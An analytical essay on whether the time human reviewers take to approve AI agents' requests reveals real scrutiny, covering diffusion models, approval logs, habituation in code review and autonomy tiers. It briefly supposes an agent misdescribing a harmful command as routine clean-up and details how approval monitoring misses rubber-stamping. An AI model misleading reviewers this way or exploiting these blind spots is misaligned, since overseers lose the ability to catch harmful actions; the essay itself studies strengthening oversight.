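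Johnson told 24 participants that the disease was mild and that they would earn a £1.50 bonus, which would shrink if their accuracy fell below 75%. The other 28 read that the disease was life-threatening and its treatment invasive, and saw a warning on the screen. Their bonus was £4.50, but it would start to shrink below 90% accuracy and disappear at 75%. Anyone who simply followed the AI would have scored 70% and lost all of it. (In the end, Johnson paid everyone the full £4.50.)

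Johnson expected the higher stakes to make people slower, more accurate and less inclined to follow wrong advice. People facing higher stakes were 0.44 standard deviations slower when they had the AI's advice. But they were no more accurate, and they gave the wrong answer more often when the AI was wrong.

Johnson then looked at how time related to individual decisions, starting with cases where a participant had been right alone and the AI was wrong. In the low-stakes group, decisions that took one standard deviation longer had 3.09 times the odds of keeping the right answer. If someone had a 40% chance of keeping it at the average time, the chance would be about 67% at one standard deviation longer. In the higher-stakes group, this odds ratio was multiplied by 0.32, which brings it to about 1, so longer decisions were no more likely than shorter ones to keep the right answer.

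Johnson's estimates support the claim that the benefit of taking longer disappeared under higher stakes. They don't support Johnson's stronger claim that participants under higher stakes deferred more to wrong advice the longer they took.

Even the benefit in the low-stakes group may not have come from better judgement. When a participant's first answer was wrong and the AI was right, those who took longer were less likely to accept the correction (odds ratio 0.58). Participants who took longer tended to keep their first answer, whether it was right or wrong. A reviewer who hesitates and then follows their first impression would look the same in an approval log as one who hesitates and catches a mistake.

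These results come from a small group of online workers, not experts, and they are imprecise. The factor of 0.32 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.78. Participants chose how long to take, so they may have been slow because they already doubted their answer, in which case the delay didn't cause the outcome. Both groups rated the diagnosis as equally important, so it is unclear how the higher stakes changed their thinking. Johnson set the stakes for the task as a whole, whereas a reviewer may face a trivial request and a dangerous one within the same minute.

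Higher stakes don't reliably slow people down. Wolf and Lappe (2022), in *Motivation by reward jointly improves speed and accuracy*, asked 36 people to move their eyes to a target while ignoring a distractor. The chance of earning up to 10 cents made them faster and more accurate. The faster responses are unsurprising because the reward shrank with delay, but a lower threshold alone would have produced more errors. In the fitted model, the reward also raised the drift rate. A reviewer who concentrates harder on an important request may likewise finish it sooner.

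### Why more caution can preserve a mistake

Johnson suggests that participants found it hard to check their own judgement and, under pressure, deferred to the AI. The drift-diffusion model offers a more general reason why extra time may not help. A higher threshold reduces the influence of noise, so the reviewer's answer more closely follows the evidence they sample. This improves the answer only if that evidence bears on the possible error.

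An agent might describe a harmful command as a routine clean-up. A reviewer who reads the command itself might have a drift rate of −0.5, towards rejection, but expect requests to be safe and so start 0.75 above the midpoint. A reviewer who reads only the description might have a drift rate of 0.5, towards approval, and start at the midpoint. The table shows how often each would approve the command with a low and a high threshold separation.

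| | Approves at a = 2.5 | Approves at a = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reads the command, expects it to be safe | 57% | 27% |
| Reads only the description, expects nothing | 78% | 88% |

Extra caution halves the first reviewer's mistakes, because a longer look at good evidence can overcome a favourable expectation. But it makes the second reviewer's mistakes more common. The second reviewer also takes more than twice as long (3.0 time units instead of 1.4) and would probably feel more confident, having seen more evidence for the decision.

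There is some evidence that trust in AI affects how people weigh evidence more than which way they lean at the start. In *A race to belief*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) asked 102 students in Colombia whether they would rather consult an AI or a person in 30 imagined situations. The fitted drift rate strongly favoured the AI for factual questions (1.26) and favoured the human for personal ones (0.70). The starting point was almost neutral for both. The result may not carry over to approvals, because the students were only choosing an adviser and the AI was always on the left of the screen. If it does, telling reviewers to take longer could strengthen their trust in an agent's account of its own actions, unless they also look at the actions.

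## Reading, waiting and distraction: logged time that is not spent deciding

A reviewer can take longer because they demand more evidence or because they stopped for lunch. In the drift-diffusion model, the lunch break would be part of non-decision time, which in the laboratory is typically only 0.1 to 0.5 seconds, according to *A practical introduction to using the drift diffusion model of decision-making* (Myers, Interian and Moustafa, 2022).

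Non-decision time includes the time people take to notice that there is something to decide, as well as the time they take to see the case and press a button. In *A quantitative description of the transition between intuitive altruism and rational deliberation*, people played many rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Their fitted non-decision time was longer in the first few rounds, then settled at 0.29 seconds in a two-person version and 0.59 seconds in a multiplayer one. These players were watching the screen for the next round, but an engineer who does other work while an agent runs may not notice its request for twenty minutes.

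Even in the laboratory, researchers have trouble separating non-decision time from decision time. Bompas, Sumner and Hedge (2024), in *Non-Decision Time*, report that published estimates range from zero, which is biologically impossible for the delay between seeing and moving, to more than a second. They measured the shortest such delay directly, by testing how late a competing image could still affect a response, and found that the models' estimates did not consistently match it, possibly because most models treat non-decision time as constant or evenly spread over a range. If it sometimes runs much longer than usual, a model may count the excess as time spent deciding. Delays in an approval log can run to hours, so a model fitted to one could easily count a lunch break as careful deliberation.

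Reading is harder to classify. A participant takes in a cloud of dots almost at once, but an engineer who reads 200 words a minute needs 90 seconds to read a 300-word request, however little evidence they require before deciding. Although the engineer can't examine the request without reading it, the time this takes depends on the length of the text and their reading speed, so it is a poor measure of caution.

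### Four clocks

Software can time an approval in at least four ways. Suppose an agent asks at 9:00 for permission to delete a folder. The engineer is in a meeting and doesn't open the request until 9:40. They read for 3 minutes, spend 2 minutes in another window checking what the folder contains, and read for another minute. Then a colleague talks to them for 5 minutes while the request stays on the screen. After one more minute of reading, the engineer approves it at 9:52.

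| Clock | Time recorded | What it includes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request created to answer | 52 minutes | The meeting and everything after it |
| First display to answer | 12 minutes | Reading, the check in the other window, the conversation |
| Window in focus | 10 minutes | Reading and the conversation, but not the check |
| Active interaction | Perhaps 1 minute | Scrolling, clicking and typing, but not reading without touching anything |

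The engineer spent 7 minutes examining the request, but none of the clocks shows that figure. The third comes closest, but it includes the conversation and omits the time spent checking the folder, which may have been the most useful part of the review. The fourth excludes the conversation but also most of the reading. Someone who scrolls idly through a long list of changes would register more activity than someone who studies a one-line command without moving the mouse.

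If a coding agent shows a request in an open window as soon as the request is created, the first two clocks start almost together. The second clock, like the first, then includes any time the person spends in a meeting, because the request is on display while nobody is looking at it.

Companies also define these times differently. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) measures the time from publishing a proposed change to merging it into the main code, while Meta counts only the time a change spends waiting on reviewers. Two companies could therefore report very different times for the same review.

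The first clock can show longer times even if nobody reviews any differently. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that code changes per developer at Meta rose by 51% in a year and attributes more than 80% of the increase to help from AI agents. Lines per change roughly doubled, and the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell over the same period. When requests arrive faster than people can review them, each one waits longer, and a manager who judges care by the first clock will think reviewers have become more careful.

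### Longer waits and more approvals

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines whether people become less careful as they review more code written by AI agents. It uses public records from GitHub, a site where developers share code and review proposed changes, called pull requests. The study covers 11,429 reviews submitted over seven months by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least 10 pull requests from agents, and compares each person's earlier reviews with their later ones.

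Between the early and late reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the median time to a review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. The rise in approvals makes it doubtful that the longer times meant reviewers had become far more careful.

But Yu and colleagues timed each review from the opening of the pull request, the first of the four clocks. That clock includes the time before the reviewer opened the page, as well as nights and weekends. If a reviewer looks again after the agent has revised the pull request, the clock also includes the time the revision took. A wait of 13.5 hours can mean that a request arrived at 6 p.m. and someone reviewed it at 7:30 the next morning. Yu and colleagues suggest that reviewers may have had a backlog or given agents' requests a lower priority, or that agents may have submitted them at different times of day.

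The number of comments that reviewers attached to particular lines of code served as evidence of effort. When each person's reviews were divided in order into ten equal groups, the average fell from 1.01 comments per review in the first group to 0.79 in the last, a drop of 22%. Approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4% between the same two groups. People whose approval rate rose more also tended to cut their comments more (a correlation of −0.56).

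Yu and colleagues consider three explanations:

- Reviewers learned that the agents' code was usually good and reasonably approved more of it.
- Growing workloads made them slower and, in the end, more willing to approve.
- They got used to approving and stopped looking closely.

They favour the last, because they would expect reviewers who had merely gained trust to keep inspecting the code as thoroughly as before.

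The drop in comments is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because reviewers often comment to explain what they want changed. If reviewers never commented when they approved and left an average of 1.4 comments when they didn't, a rise in approvals from 27.9% to 42.4% would reduce comments per review from 1.01 to 0.81, almost all of the observed drop. This is an extreme case, since real reviewers sometimes comment on code they approve, but it shows that comments could have fallen about this much without anyone inspecting the code less. Better code would also give reviewers less to comment on.

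Other results narrow down the possible explanations. Approvals of human-written code in the same repositories fell over the period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. The agents' pull requests did not get shorter, though they could have become easier to check or better written at the same length. Approvals also tracked the number of reviews a person had done more closely than the date. This is some evidence against better code being the whole explanation, because new and experienced reviewers would have benefited from it at the same time. However, each reviewer's experience increases over time, and half of the reviewers had done 17 reviews or fewer, so the effects of experience and date are hard to separate.

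Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality and that the agents received updates during the year. If the code improved, it would have been reasonable for reviewers to approve more of it, and also to expect good code and so require less evidence for each approval. The data also can't show how long anyone spent looking at the code, so a review submitted after 13.5 hours may have involved half an hour of reading or five seconds.

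### A clock that starts partway through the reading

Experimenters can control timing much more closely, but the times they record can still be hard to interpret. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people recruited online to make predictions about individuals, such as whether a student would pass a course. Each person judged 20 cases, with a table of facts and an AI's prediction for each. Some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

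People who saw the extremely persuasive explanations took much longer to answer, but the four groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. Explanations also made people somewhat more likely to follow the AI's prediction, including when it was wrong.

The explanations appeared word by word, and the clock started only when the last word was on the screen. About a quarter of the words came after a pause of 250 milliseconds, so a 100-word explanation would have taken about 6 seconds to appear. Few people can read that fast. The logged time therefore excluded the start of the reading but probably included much of the rest, along with the decision. For people who saw only a prediction, the clock started as soon as the prediction appeared, so they did not get those extra seconds to study the facts beforehand.

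The three styles of explanation are easier to compare with one another because they were similar in length and reading difficulty, so something about the extreme style probably slowed people down. They may have weighed its arguments, reread its exaggerated language or wondered whether to trust it, but we can't tell which from the response times. The result is also tentative, because Marusich and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance and response times varied a great deal.

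In one study, the researchers dropped any answer that took more than three standard deviations above that person's average time, which removed 145 of 6,400 answers before the analysis. Researchers often exclude very slow answers because they suspect the person's attention had lapsed.

### Lapses of attention and extreme times

*Investigating the role of attentional effort in the efficacy of goal-setting* (Strayer and Unsworth, 2025) traces the old idea that very slow answers are lapses to the psychologist Bills. Bills noticed that people doing repetitive mental tasks occasionally took more than twice their average time to answer. These "blocks" became more frequent as the task went on, and Bills thought they were a way of taking short breaks. Later researchers treated them as moments when attention had moved to something else.

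*Fluctuating Minds* tested whether slow responses indicate mind-wandering. When people responded unusually slowly during a monotonous task, a computer immediately asked what they had been thinking about. People were generally slower before they reported being off task, but 23% of the slow responses came before reports of being on task, so the study concludes that response times alone are not a reliable index of mind-wandering. They are an even worse index of care, since most of the unusually slow responses in this task came from people who said they weren't paying attention to it.

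*Self-reported mind wandering reflects executive control and selective attention* describes response times as more variable before people report that their minds have wandered. A distracted reviewer may therefore approve one request quickly, without thinking, and leave the next one open for a minute.

Careful searching and mind wandering can also both lengthen response times in the same task. In the experiments on searching for rare targets, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* found that people took longer to correctly answer "absent" when targets were more common, which is what more thorough searching would produce. They also took slightly longer when their minds were wandering.

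Strayer and Unsworth found that people can become faster and more attentive at once. They asked 80 students to press the key that matched the position of an X on the screen. They told half to be as quick as possible and gave the other half a target time to beat, which fell from 450 to 350 milliseconds over the session. They asked both groups to keep accuracy above 95%. Students with target times had fewer lapses and fewer unrelated thoughts, and their pupils widened more, which Strayer and Unsworth interpret as a sign of effort. The task required almost no judgement, though. A reviewer with a target time might pay closer attention but still stop before finding the problem in a difficult request.

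A lapse in attention may add a second to an answer in a laboratory, but an interruption in an office can add an hour, and a few of these can account for most of an average. Suppose a reviewer approves ten requests in 6, 8, 9, 10, 10, 11, 12, 14, 20 and 3,600 seconds. The mean is 370 seconds, which suggests about six minutes per request, but the median is 10.5 seconds, and without the longest time the mean would be about 11 seconds.

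The rule that Marusich and colleagues used would not remove the 3,600 seconds, because that one value raises the standard deviation to 1,135 seconds and the cut-off to 3,775 seconds. No value in a set of ten or fewer can be more than three standard deviations above the mean, however extreme it is, because an extreme value also increases the standard deviation. Bills's rule of twice the mean would remove the 3,600 seconds, since its limit would be 740 seconds.

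The median is a better guide to how long this reviewer typically takes, but it doesn't show what happened during the hour. The reviewer may have gone to lunch, or may have been investigating the one request that looked dangerous. In the second case, discarding the longest time as an outlier would remove the best evidence of scrutiny in the log.

### Measuring time spent looking

Meta (2022) describes on its engineering blog two measures of code review meant to separate waiting from looking. One of them, "Time In Review", is how long a change waits for reviewers to act, added up over all rounds. In early 2021 the median was a few hours, but the slowest quarter of reviews took up to a day longer. Engineers with slow reviews were less satisfied, so Meta set out to shorten the waits.

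Meta was concerned that pushing for faster code review would encourage people to approve changes without reading them. So it also tracked "Eyeball Time", the total time reviewers spent looking at a change, and expected this to fall if people began to rubber-stamp. A new chat message reminding reviewers about overdue changes reduced the average Time In Review by 7%. Meta's post does not report what happened to Eyeball Time.

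Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023) reported both measures for a later experiment at Meta in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*. Authors at Meta sometimes ask a whole team to review a change, and each member may assume that someone else will do it. The experiment randomly divided 12,500 authors into two groups, and for one group the software also assigned each change sent to a team to a particular person. Changes in that group spent 11.6% less time in review, with no statistically significant change in how long reviewers spent looking at them. A manager who saw only the time in review might have concluded that the reviewers had become careless.

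Rigby and colleagues define looking time as time on the review page. This is closest to the third clock, so it can exclude checks in other windows and include time when the reviewer is looking elsewhere. According to InfoQ (2025), Meta measures how long engineers take to write code by combining records from code editors, version control and operating systems. Similar records might capture some of reviewers' work outside the review page.

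A five-line change needs less reading than a five-hundred-line one, so looking time also has to be compared with the size of the change. Rigby and colleagues mention that a review tool from SmartBear has done this since 2006 to identify reviewers who looked too briefly for the amount of code.

In another randomised trial at Meta, reviewers spent longer looking at code changes because they had more code to check. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani et al., 2025) tested a tool that reads a reviewer's comment and suggests a fix. When reviewers could see these suggestions, they spent 6.7% longer looking at each change. Feedback from engineers indicated that they felt obliged to check the AI's code as well as the author's. When the tool hid the suggestions from reviewers by default, the increase was no longer statistically significant.

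Reviewers in this trial spent the extra time on the AI's suggestions. They were probably scrutinizing them, but they may have examined the author's code no more closely than before. Meta treated the increase as a drawback and changed the tool to remove it, although it had introduced the same metric to make sure reviewers didn't spend too little time looking.

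## Separating caution from case difficulty with statistical models

A perfect record of how long a reviewer looked at each request would not show whether that time was long or short for that request. Statistical models are meant to estimate this from data on many requests and reviewers. The simplest models compare each time with a norm for the request. The drift-diffusion model also uses the reviewer's mistakes, and is meant to estimate caution itself.

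### Comparing each time with a norm

Exam designers have much the same problem as the manager. When a student answers a question in 12 seconds, they may have rushed, or the question may have been short. Van der Linden's lognormal model of 2006, which *A New Fit Assessment Framework for Common Factor Models Using Generalized Residuals* (2024) describes as one of the most widely used for response times, estimates one number for each question and one for each person. In words, the version in *A Multidimensional Hierarchical Framework for Modeling Speed and Ability* (2018) is

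log time = time demand of the case − speed of the person + noise.

The time demand is the logarithm of the norm, the typical time for a person of average speed. Response times have a long tail of slow answers, and taking logarithms makes their distribution roughly symmetrical. Researchers have done this since at least 1983, according to *Modelling and Using Response Times in Online Courses* (2018). Using logarithms also means that, in the model, a person is faster or slower than others by a constant proportion.

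Suppose a reviewer usually takes 0.8 times the norm, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale, and the reviewer approves a request in 12 seconds. If the norm for that request is 40 seconds, we would expect this reviewer to take 32. The logarithm of 12 is 0.98 below the logarithm of 32, so the approval was 1.96 standard deviations faster than expected. If the norm is 10 seconds, we would expect the reviewer to take 8, so the same approval was 0.81 standard deviations slower than expected.

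A time as short as the first should occur by chance in only about one approval in 40, so it is worth checking. But a reviewer who never rushed would still have about 25 times that short in 1,000 approvals.

*A Latent Variable Model for Response Times with Individual-Specific Change-Points* (2026) extends the approach to let each person's speed change partway through a test, for instance because they tire or put in less effort. A similar model might find the point in a long session where a reviewer began to approve faster. But it would not show whether the reviewer had stopped reading or had learned to recognise harmless requests.

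A bigger problem is that the norms reflect how long people take, which may be less than a case requires. Suppose a request needs 40 seconds of reading, but everyone on the team skims it in 10. The norm will be 10 seconds, so a reviewer who skims will match it. If a reviewer who usually works at the team's pace reads the whole request, they will be 2.8 standard deviations slower than the norm, just as if they had spent the extra time on the phone.

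The model can also fail to flag one careless reviewer on a careful team. If that person always takes a quarter of the usual time, the model will treat this as their normal speed, and none of their approvals will stand out. The habit will show up only in the estimate of their speed, which would look the same for an expert or a fast reader.

After the model adjusts for the case and the person, the remaining difference still mixes caution, reading speed and distraction. A reviewer who takes twice as long as expected is 1.4 standard deviations slow, whether they spent the extra time checking the command or answering a message. *Modelling and Using Response Times in Online Courses* mentions a model by Beck that includes question length when estimating whether students are disengaged. Adjusting for request length would similarly help account for reading time, but not for interruptions.

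The norms also require several people to decide the same case. *A New Fit Assessment Framework* analyses data from 744 schoolchildren who all answered the same eight questions. An engineer may be the only person who sees a particular permission request, so the company would have to base the norm on similar requests, perhaps of the same type and length. These can still differ a lot in difficulty. And if one engineer reviews all the database changes while another reviews all the file listings, the model can't separate a reviewer's slowness from the difficulty of the cases.

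Finally, caution doesn't slow people down by a constant proportion. In the earlier example of two reviewers, the careful one took 1.6 times as long as the hasty one on easy cases and 2.4 times as long on hard ones. The lognormal model allows only one ratio. *A Multidimensional Hierarchical Framework* gives each person different speeds for different kinds of task, which would help if the company knew in advance which requests were hard.

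### Estimating caution from mistakes and times

If we know how often a reviewer is right, the drift-diffusion model can help separate caution from case difficulty. Weak evidence and caution both slow people down, but weak evidence makes them less accurate, while caution makes them more accurate. *An EZ Bayesian hierarchical drift diffusion model for response time and accuracy* (Chávez De la Peña and Vandekerckhove, 2025) explains that Wagenmakers, van der Maas and Grasman developed a simplified version, called EZ-diffusion, because the full model is difficult to fit. EZ-diffusion assumes that the starting point is midway between the thresholds and that only the noise varies from case to case.

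EZ-diffusion needs three figures: the proportion of correct answers (P), and the mean (M) and variance (V) of the response times for correct answers. The model's equations predict these from the drift rate v, the threshold separation a and the non-decision time. EZ-diffusion solves the equations in reverse. With s = 1 and P above one half,

L = log(P / (1 − P))

v = [L × (P²L − PL + P − ½) / V]^(1/4)

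a = L / v

non-decision time = M − (a/2v) × (1 − exp(−va)) / (1 + exp(−va)).

The hasty reviewer is right on 65.1% of hard cases, and the variance of their decision times is 1.51. L is 0.623, and the expression in square brackets is 0.00386. Its fourth root gives a drift rate of 0.249, and dividing L by this gives a threshold separation of 2.50. These round to the example's starting values, v = 0.25 and a = 2.5.

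The average time, which a manager would probably look at first, affects only the non-decision time and not these two estimates. The hasty reviewer needs 1.51 time units on average to decide a hard case, so if the log shows an average of 4.51, the last formula gives a non-decision time of 3.

EZ-diffusion can correct a misleading comparison of decision times. Suppose that 90% of the careful reviewer's cases are easy and 90% of the hasty reviewer's are hard. The careful reviewer averages 1.27 time units per case and the hasty one 1.42, so the hasty reviewer looks more careful. With enough cases to measure accuracy and variance precisely, the method gives a threshold separation of 3.6 for the careful reviewer and 2.5 for the hasty one. The true values are 4 and 2.5. The estimates are in the right order even though each reviewer's cases vary in difficulty, which violates an assumption of the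 formulas.

Interruptions distort the estimates much more. A constant delay would only raise the estimate of non-decision time, but interruptions are irregular, so they increase the variance. Suppose the hasty reviewer handles only hard cases, and a random one in ten reviews includes an interruption of 10 time units. The variance rises from 1.51 to 10.51. The formulas then give a threshold separation of 4.1, which makes the hasty reviewer appear slightly more cautious than the careful one really is.

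A negative estimate of non-decision time would be a warning sign, because the true value cannot be negative. In this example, the estimate is 1.5 units too low, so it will be negative unless the true value is at least 1.5 units, which it easily could be in an office. *Sequential Effects on Reaction Time Distributions* notes the criticism that EZ-diffusion is especially vulnerable to lapses of attention and fast guesses. *Limited interactions between space- and feature-based attention in visually sparse displays* uses a robust version that tries to separate out response times contaminated by a lapse, but this version might discard times lengthened by a long investigation as well as those lengthened by lunch breaks.

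The assumption about the starting point also fails when reviewers expect requests to be safe. *Sequential Effects on Reaction Time Distributions* describes EZ2, an extension by Grasman and colleagues that estimates the starting point from the average time of wrong answers. To use it, the company needs enough wrong answers to calculate a reliable average.

### Why reviewers who make no mistakes are hard to measure

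On 100 easy cases, the careful reviewer should make 0.03 mistakes on average and the hasty one 0.7. Each will often make none, in which case P is 1, L is infinite, and the formulas cannot be used.

The usual remedy for a perfect score is to treat it as if the person had made half a mistake. *Attention Networks in Deaf Youth*, for example, adjusts perfect scores by 1/(2N), where N is the number of decisions. With this adjustment, the careful reviewer's estimated threshold separation is 2.98 after 100 easy cases without a mistake and 3.85 after 1,000, even though the reviewer's caution hasn't changed. The hasty reviewer's estimate would be 2.60 after 100 cases without a mistake, so the estimated difference between the two reviewers would be only 0.4, when the true difference is 1.5.

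More sophisticated fitting can't fully solve this, because very different reviewers can produce nearly the same response times on easy cases. The careful reviewer has a threshold separation of 4 and a drift rate of 2. A reviewer with a separation of 3, a drift rate of 1.78 and a non-decision time 0.17 units longer would have response times with the same mean and variance. The second reviewer would make more mistakes, but still only in about one in 200 cases.

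In *Parameter identifiability in evidence-accumulation models*, Lüken, Heathcote and colleagues (2025) tested how many mistakes are enough to estimate a drift-diffusion model's parameters accurately. They simulated decisions from known parameters, fitted the full model to those decisions, and compared the estimates with the true values. The table shows the correlation between true and estimated threshold separation. A correlation of 1 would mean that the estimates ranked the simulated people perfectly.

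| Share of wrong answers | 150 decisions each | 1,200 decisions each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 1% | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| 5% | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| 15% | 0.85 | 0.98 |

When mistakes were rare, the model tended to overestimate both caution and drift rate. It recovered their ratio well even when there were no mistakes, but this doesn't help the manager much. In clear cases the average decision time is about a/2v, so the ratio adds little to the decision times.

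Lüken and colleagues recommend error rates of 15% to 35% when each person makes only about 150 decisions. For large numbers of decisions, they recommend at least 5%, although 2% may be enough for the drift-diffusion model. They suspect that the absolute number of mistakes matters most. Both 15% of 150 decisions and 2% of 1,200 come to about two dozen mistakes. They describe their results as an upper bound, because the simulated people behaved exactly as the model assumes.

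Their simulations also suggest that when mistakes are rare, a company can estimate caution more easily if the same people decide some cases under instructions to be fast and others under instructions to be accurate. Varying the difficulty of the cases did not help in the same way. A company might therefore learn more by asking reviewers to take extra care for a week than by giving them a wider mix of requests. This works only if the instruction changes caution but not the drift rate, as the simulations assumed.

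### Fitting many reviewers at once

A company with many reviewers can estimate everyone's parameters together. In a hierarchical Bayesian model, each reviewer has their own drift rate, threshold separation and non-decision time, but the model treats these as draws from a distribution for the whole group. When there is little data on a reviewer, their estimates depend more on data from the others. The company can also add predictors to the model, for example to estimate how reviewers' experience relates to their drift rate.

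Chávez De la Peña and Vandekerckhove built a fast version of this from the EZ-diffusion equations. It uses only each person's number of correct answers and the mean and variance of their response times, and treats these as noisy measurements of what the drift-diffusion model predicts. Researchers can run it in general-purpose statistical software such as JAGS, Stan or PyMC, or in JASP, which has a graphical interface.

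In simulations, the method estimated the effects of predictors well, though its estimates of some parameters were biased. Adding decisions from new people improved the estimated effects more than adding the same number from existing people. The method is therefore better suited to questions about a whole team, such as whether experienced reviewers get better evidence from a request, than to questions about one person. A reviewer with 20 approvals and no known mistakes will get an estimate close to the team average, which could hide that the reviewer isn't reading the requests.

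Researchers can also model inattention directly. Bian and colleagues used a model in which participants switch between an engaged state and a lapsed one. They found that people with depression were engaged less often than healthy volunteers and took longer to decide when they were engaged. Brain activity was related to how people decided in the engaged state but not in the lapsed one, which is some evidence that the two states really differ.

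The same idea is attractive for approvals, but the lapsed state would have to change. Bian and colleagues assume that a lapsed participant is equally likely to pick either answer, whereas a reviewer who has stopped paying attention will probably approve nearly everything. If the model defined lapses that way, it would be hard to use it to tell an inattentive reviewer from an attentive one who sees only harmless requests.

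### A blind test of the models

Dutilh and colleagues tested whether experts could use these models to work out what had happened in a real experiment. Twenty students judged the direction of moving dots. The experimenters varied the difficulty of the displays, told the students to be either fast or accurate, and in some blocks made one direction twice as common as the other. They made 14 data sets from the results, each comparing two conditions.

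Seventeen teams analysed the data without knowing how the conditions differed. For each data set, they judged whether ease, caution, bias and non-decision time had changed, and in which direction. No two teams used exactly the same method. On average, teams were right in 71% of their 56 judgements, and the best team, which used EZ2, was right in 84%. Answering "no difference" every time would have scored 52%, because many of the factors had not changed.

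Two teams fitted no model and judged from summary statistics, yet they averaged 74%. Dutilh and colleagues point out that these teams relied on years of experience with the models, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary manager could do as well.

The most common mistakes involved caution. When the experimenters had changed only the instructions, teams using the diffusion model tended to report that non-decision time had also changed. Teams using the linear ballistic accumulator tended to report a change in ease. The second mistake is worse for the manager, who is trying to tell caution from difficulty.

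Some of these may not have been mistakes. If people told to be accurate also press the button more slowly, the teams that reported a longer non-decision time were right. When the teams' answers are scored on that assumption, the simple diffusion model's average rises to 83% and the linear ballistic accumulator's falls to 56%. It's hard to say how accurate the models are without knowing exactly what the instructions changed.

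Smith and Lilburn (2020), in *Vision for the blind*, attribute part of the problem to the task. The models assume that evidence arrives at full strength from the start. With moving dots, the visual system seems to need around 400 milliseconds to build up a sense of the overall direction, so the evidence improves gradually. When Smith and Lilburn reanalysed the data with a model that allows for this, it fitted better overall and gave more meaningful estimates. They think further tests of this kind will achieve little if they ignore how people perceive the task.

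This defends the general approach but gives little support for applying a standard model to approvals. Standard models assume that evidence arrives at a steady rate from the start, which is probably less accurate for reading than for watching moving dots. A reviewer reading a long command may get no useful evidence until they reach the one dangerous option near the end.

Smith and Lilburn also list six earlier studies in which telling people to hurry appeared to lower their drift rates. They consider this the most challenging finding, because asking for less evidence shouldn't make the evidence worse. Dutilh and colleagues suggest that people told to be accurate may simply try harder. If reviewers do the same, a request for extra care could raise their drift rate as well as their caution, and the higher drift rate might then be mistaken for a sign that the cases had become easier.

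Simpler models don't seem to be worse at detecting differences between groups. Van Ravenzwaaij and colleagues simulated experiments with two groups of 10 to 50 people, who each made 50 to 200 decisions. They generated the data from the full diffusion model and checked how often each method found a true difference between the groups. EZ-diffusion, the simpler model, detected differences in drift rate and threshold separation more often than the full model did, and did equally well for non-decision time. It didn't produce more false alarms.

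The simplified model can beat the full model, even though the full model produced the data, because it has fewer parameters to estimate. With limited data, the full model's estimates vary more from sample to sample, which can hide a real difference. However, the simulations only tested for differences between groups. An estimate can be precise enough to show that one team is more cautious than another on average but too imprecise to judge any one reviewer.

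### What these methods would need from approvals

The validation work used moving dots or simulated data, so it doesn't show how well the models would do on approvals. The most obvious obstacle is that the methods above require a record of which answers were right, which an approval log rarely includes.

An analyst could instead let one threshold stand for "approve" and the other for "reject", as in the earlier sections, and fit the model to the choices without knowing which were right. But people approve almost every request. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) reports that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (Vonk, 2026). *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports that users of Kiro, an Amazon coding agent, approved 97.1% of requests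 in a one-week sample.

At that rate, 1,000 requests produce about 29 rejections, and a single reviewer may contribute only a few of them. Several explanations fit the choices equally well. A reviewer might approve 97% of requests because the evidence strongly favours approval. In the drift-diffusion model, a reviewer who gets no evidence from the requests will also approve 97% if their starting point is 97% of the way from the reject threshold to the approve threshold. Rejection times could help distinguish the two, since the second reviewer should take much longer to reject a request than to approve one. With so few rejections, a couple of interruptions could hide that difference or create a false one.

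A high approval rate also doesn't establish accuracy. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that automated review caught more dangerous commands than people did in the company's tests. Software developer Simon Willison writes that in the main test, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary prompt, and only 13.6% refused it. An analyst who counted every approval as correct would have rated these testers almost perfect.

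Even if every right answer were known, the most important mistakes, approvals of harmful requests, would be scarce. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a reviewer approves nine out of ten harmful requests and refuses 1% of harmless ones. About 1.1% of the reviewer's decisions are wrong, but fewer than a tenth of these mistakes are approvals of harmful requests. The reviewer would have to decide about 11,000 requests to make ten such approvals. A company could collect ten much sooner by adding seeded cases, which are test cases with a known right answer.

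Plan approvals may be a better place to start. Vonk reports that when Claude Code presents a plan for a task, users reject 39% of them. That gives an analyst about 390 rejections per 1,000 decisions instead of about 30. However, users may reject a good plan because they prefer a different approach. Reading a plan can also take minutes and several attempts, which is further from the quick, single-stage decisions the model was designed for.

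The mix of cases that reach people is changing too. In Kiro's new feature, an AI model reviews any action that the user's permission rules don't cover, and asks the user only when it can't decide or has blocked several steps in a row. In a week of internal use, about 2% of the actions it reviewed went to the user. Users will therefore see fewer and generally harder requests, so average approval times should rise even if nobody becomes more careful. Rejections should also make up a larger share of decisions, which would make caution easier to estimate, but collecting enough decisions from each user will take longer.

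## What approval logs must record for time to be informative

Under the scheme in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a bank's approval logs would help determine which of five autonomy tiers it may assign to an AI agent. At T2, a person approves every material action, and an agent qualifies only if the log shows that reviewers take time over approvals and sometimes edit or reject what the agent proposes. If reviewers consistently approve by reflex, the bank has to classify the agent as T3, even if the software asks for approval every time. T3 is for agents that handle a whole task and ask for help only when they are uncertain or meet a defined hazard.

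The evidence for T2 includes approval latency, edit rate, rejection rate and the quality of a sample of reviews. Approval latency would reveal when someone approves long requests within a second or two, but it would also include time the reviewer spent on a lunch break. Edits are better evidence of reading, since it's hard to correct an amount or a file path without looking at it. However, a reviewer who edits the wording of an email may never check who will receive it. The rejection rate falls when reviewers become careless, but also when the agent improves. Sampled review quality comes closest to measuring scrutiny, if the people checking the sample are careful. The proposal does not specify which patterns in a log show careful review, or how the minimum standard should differ between fields.

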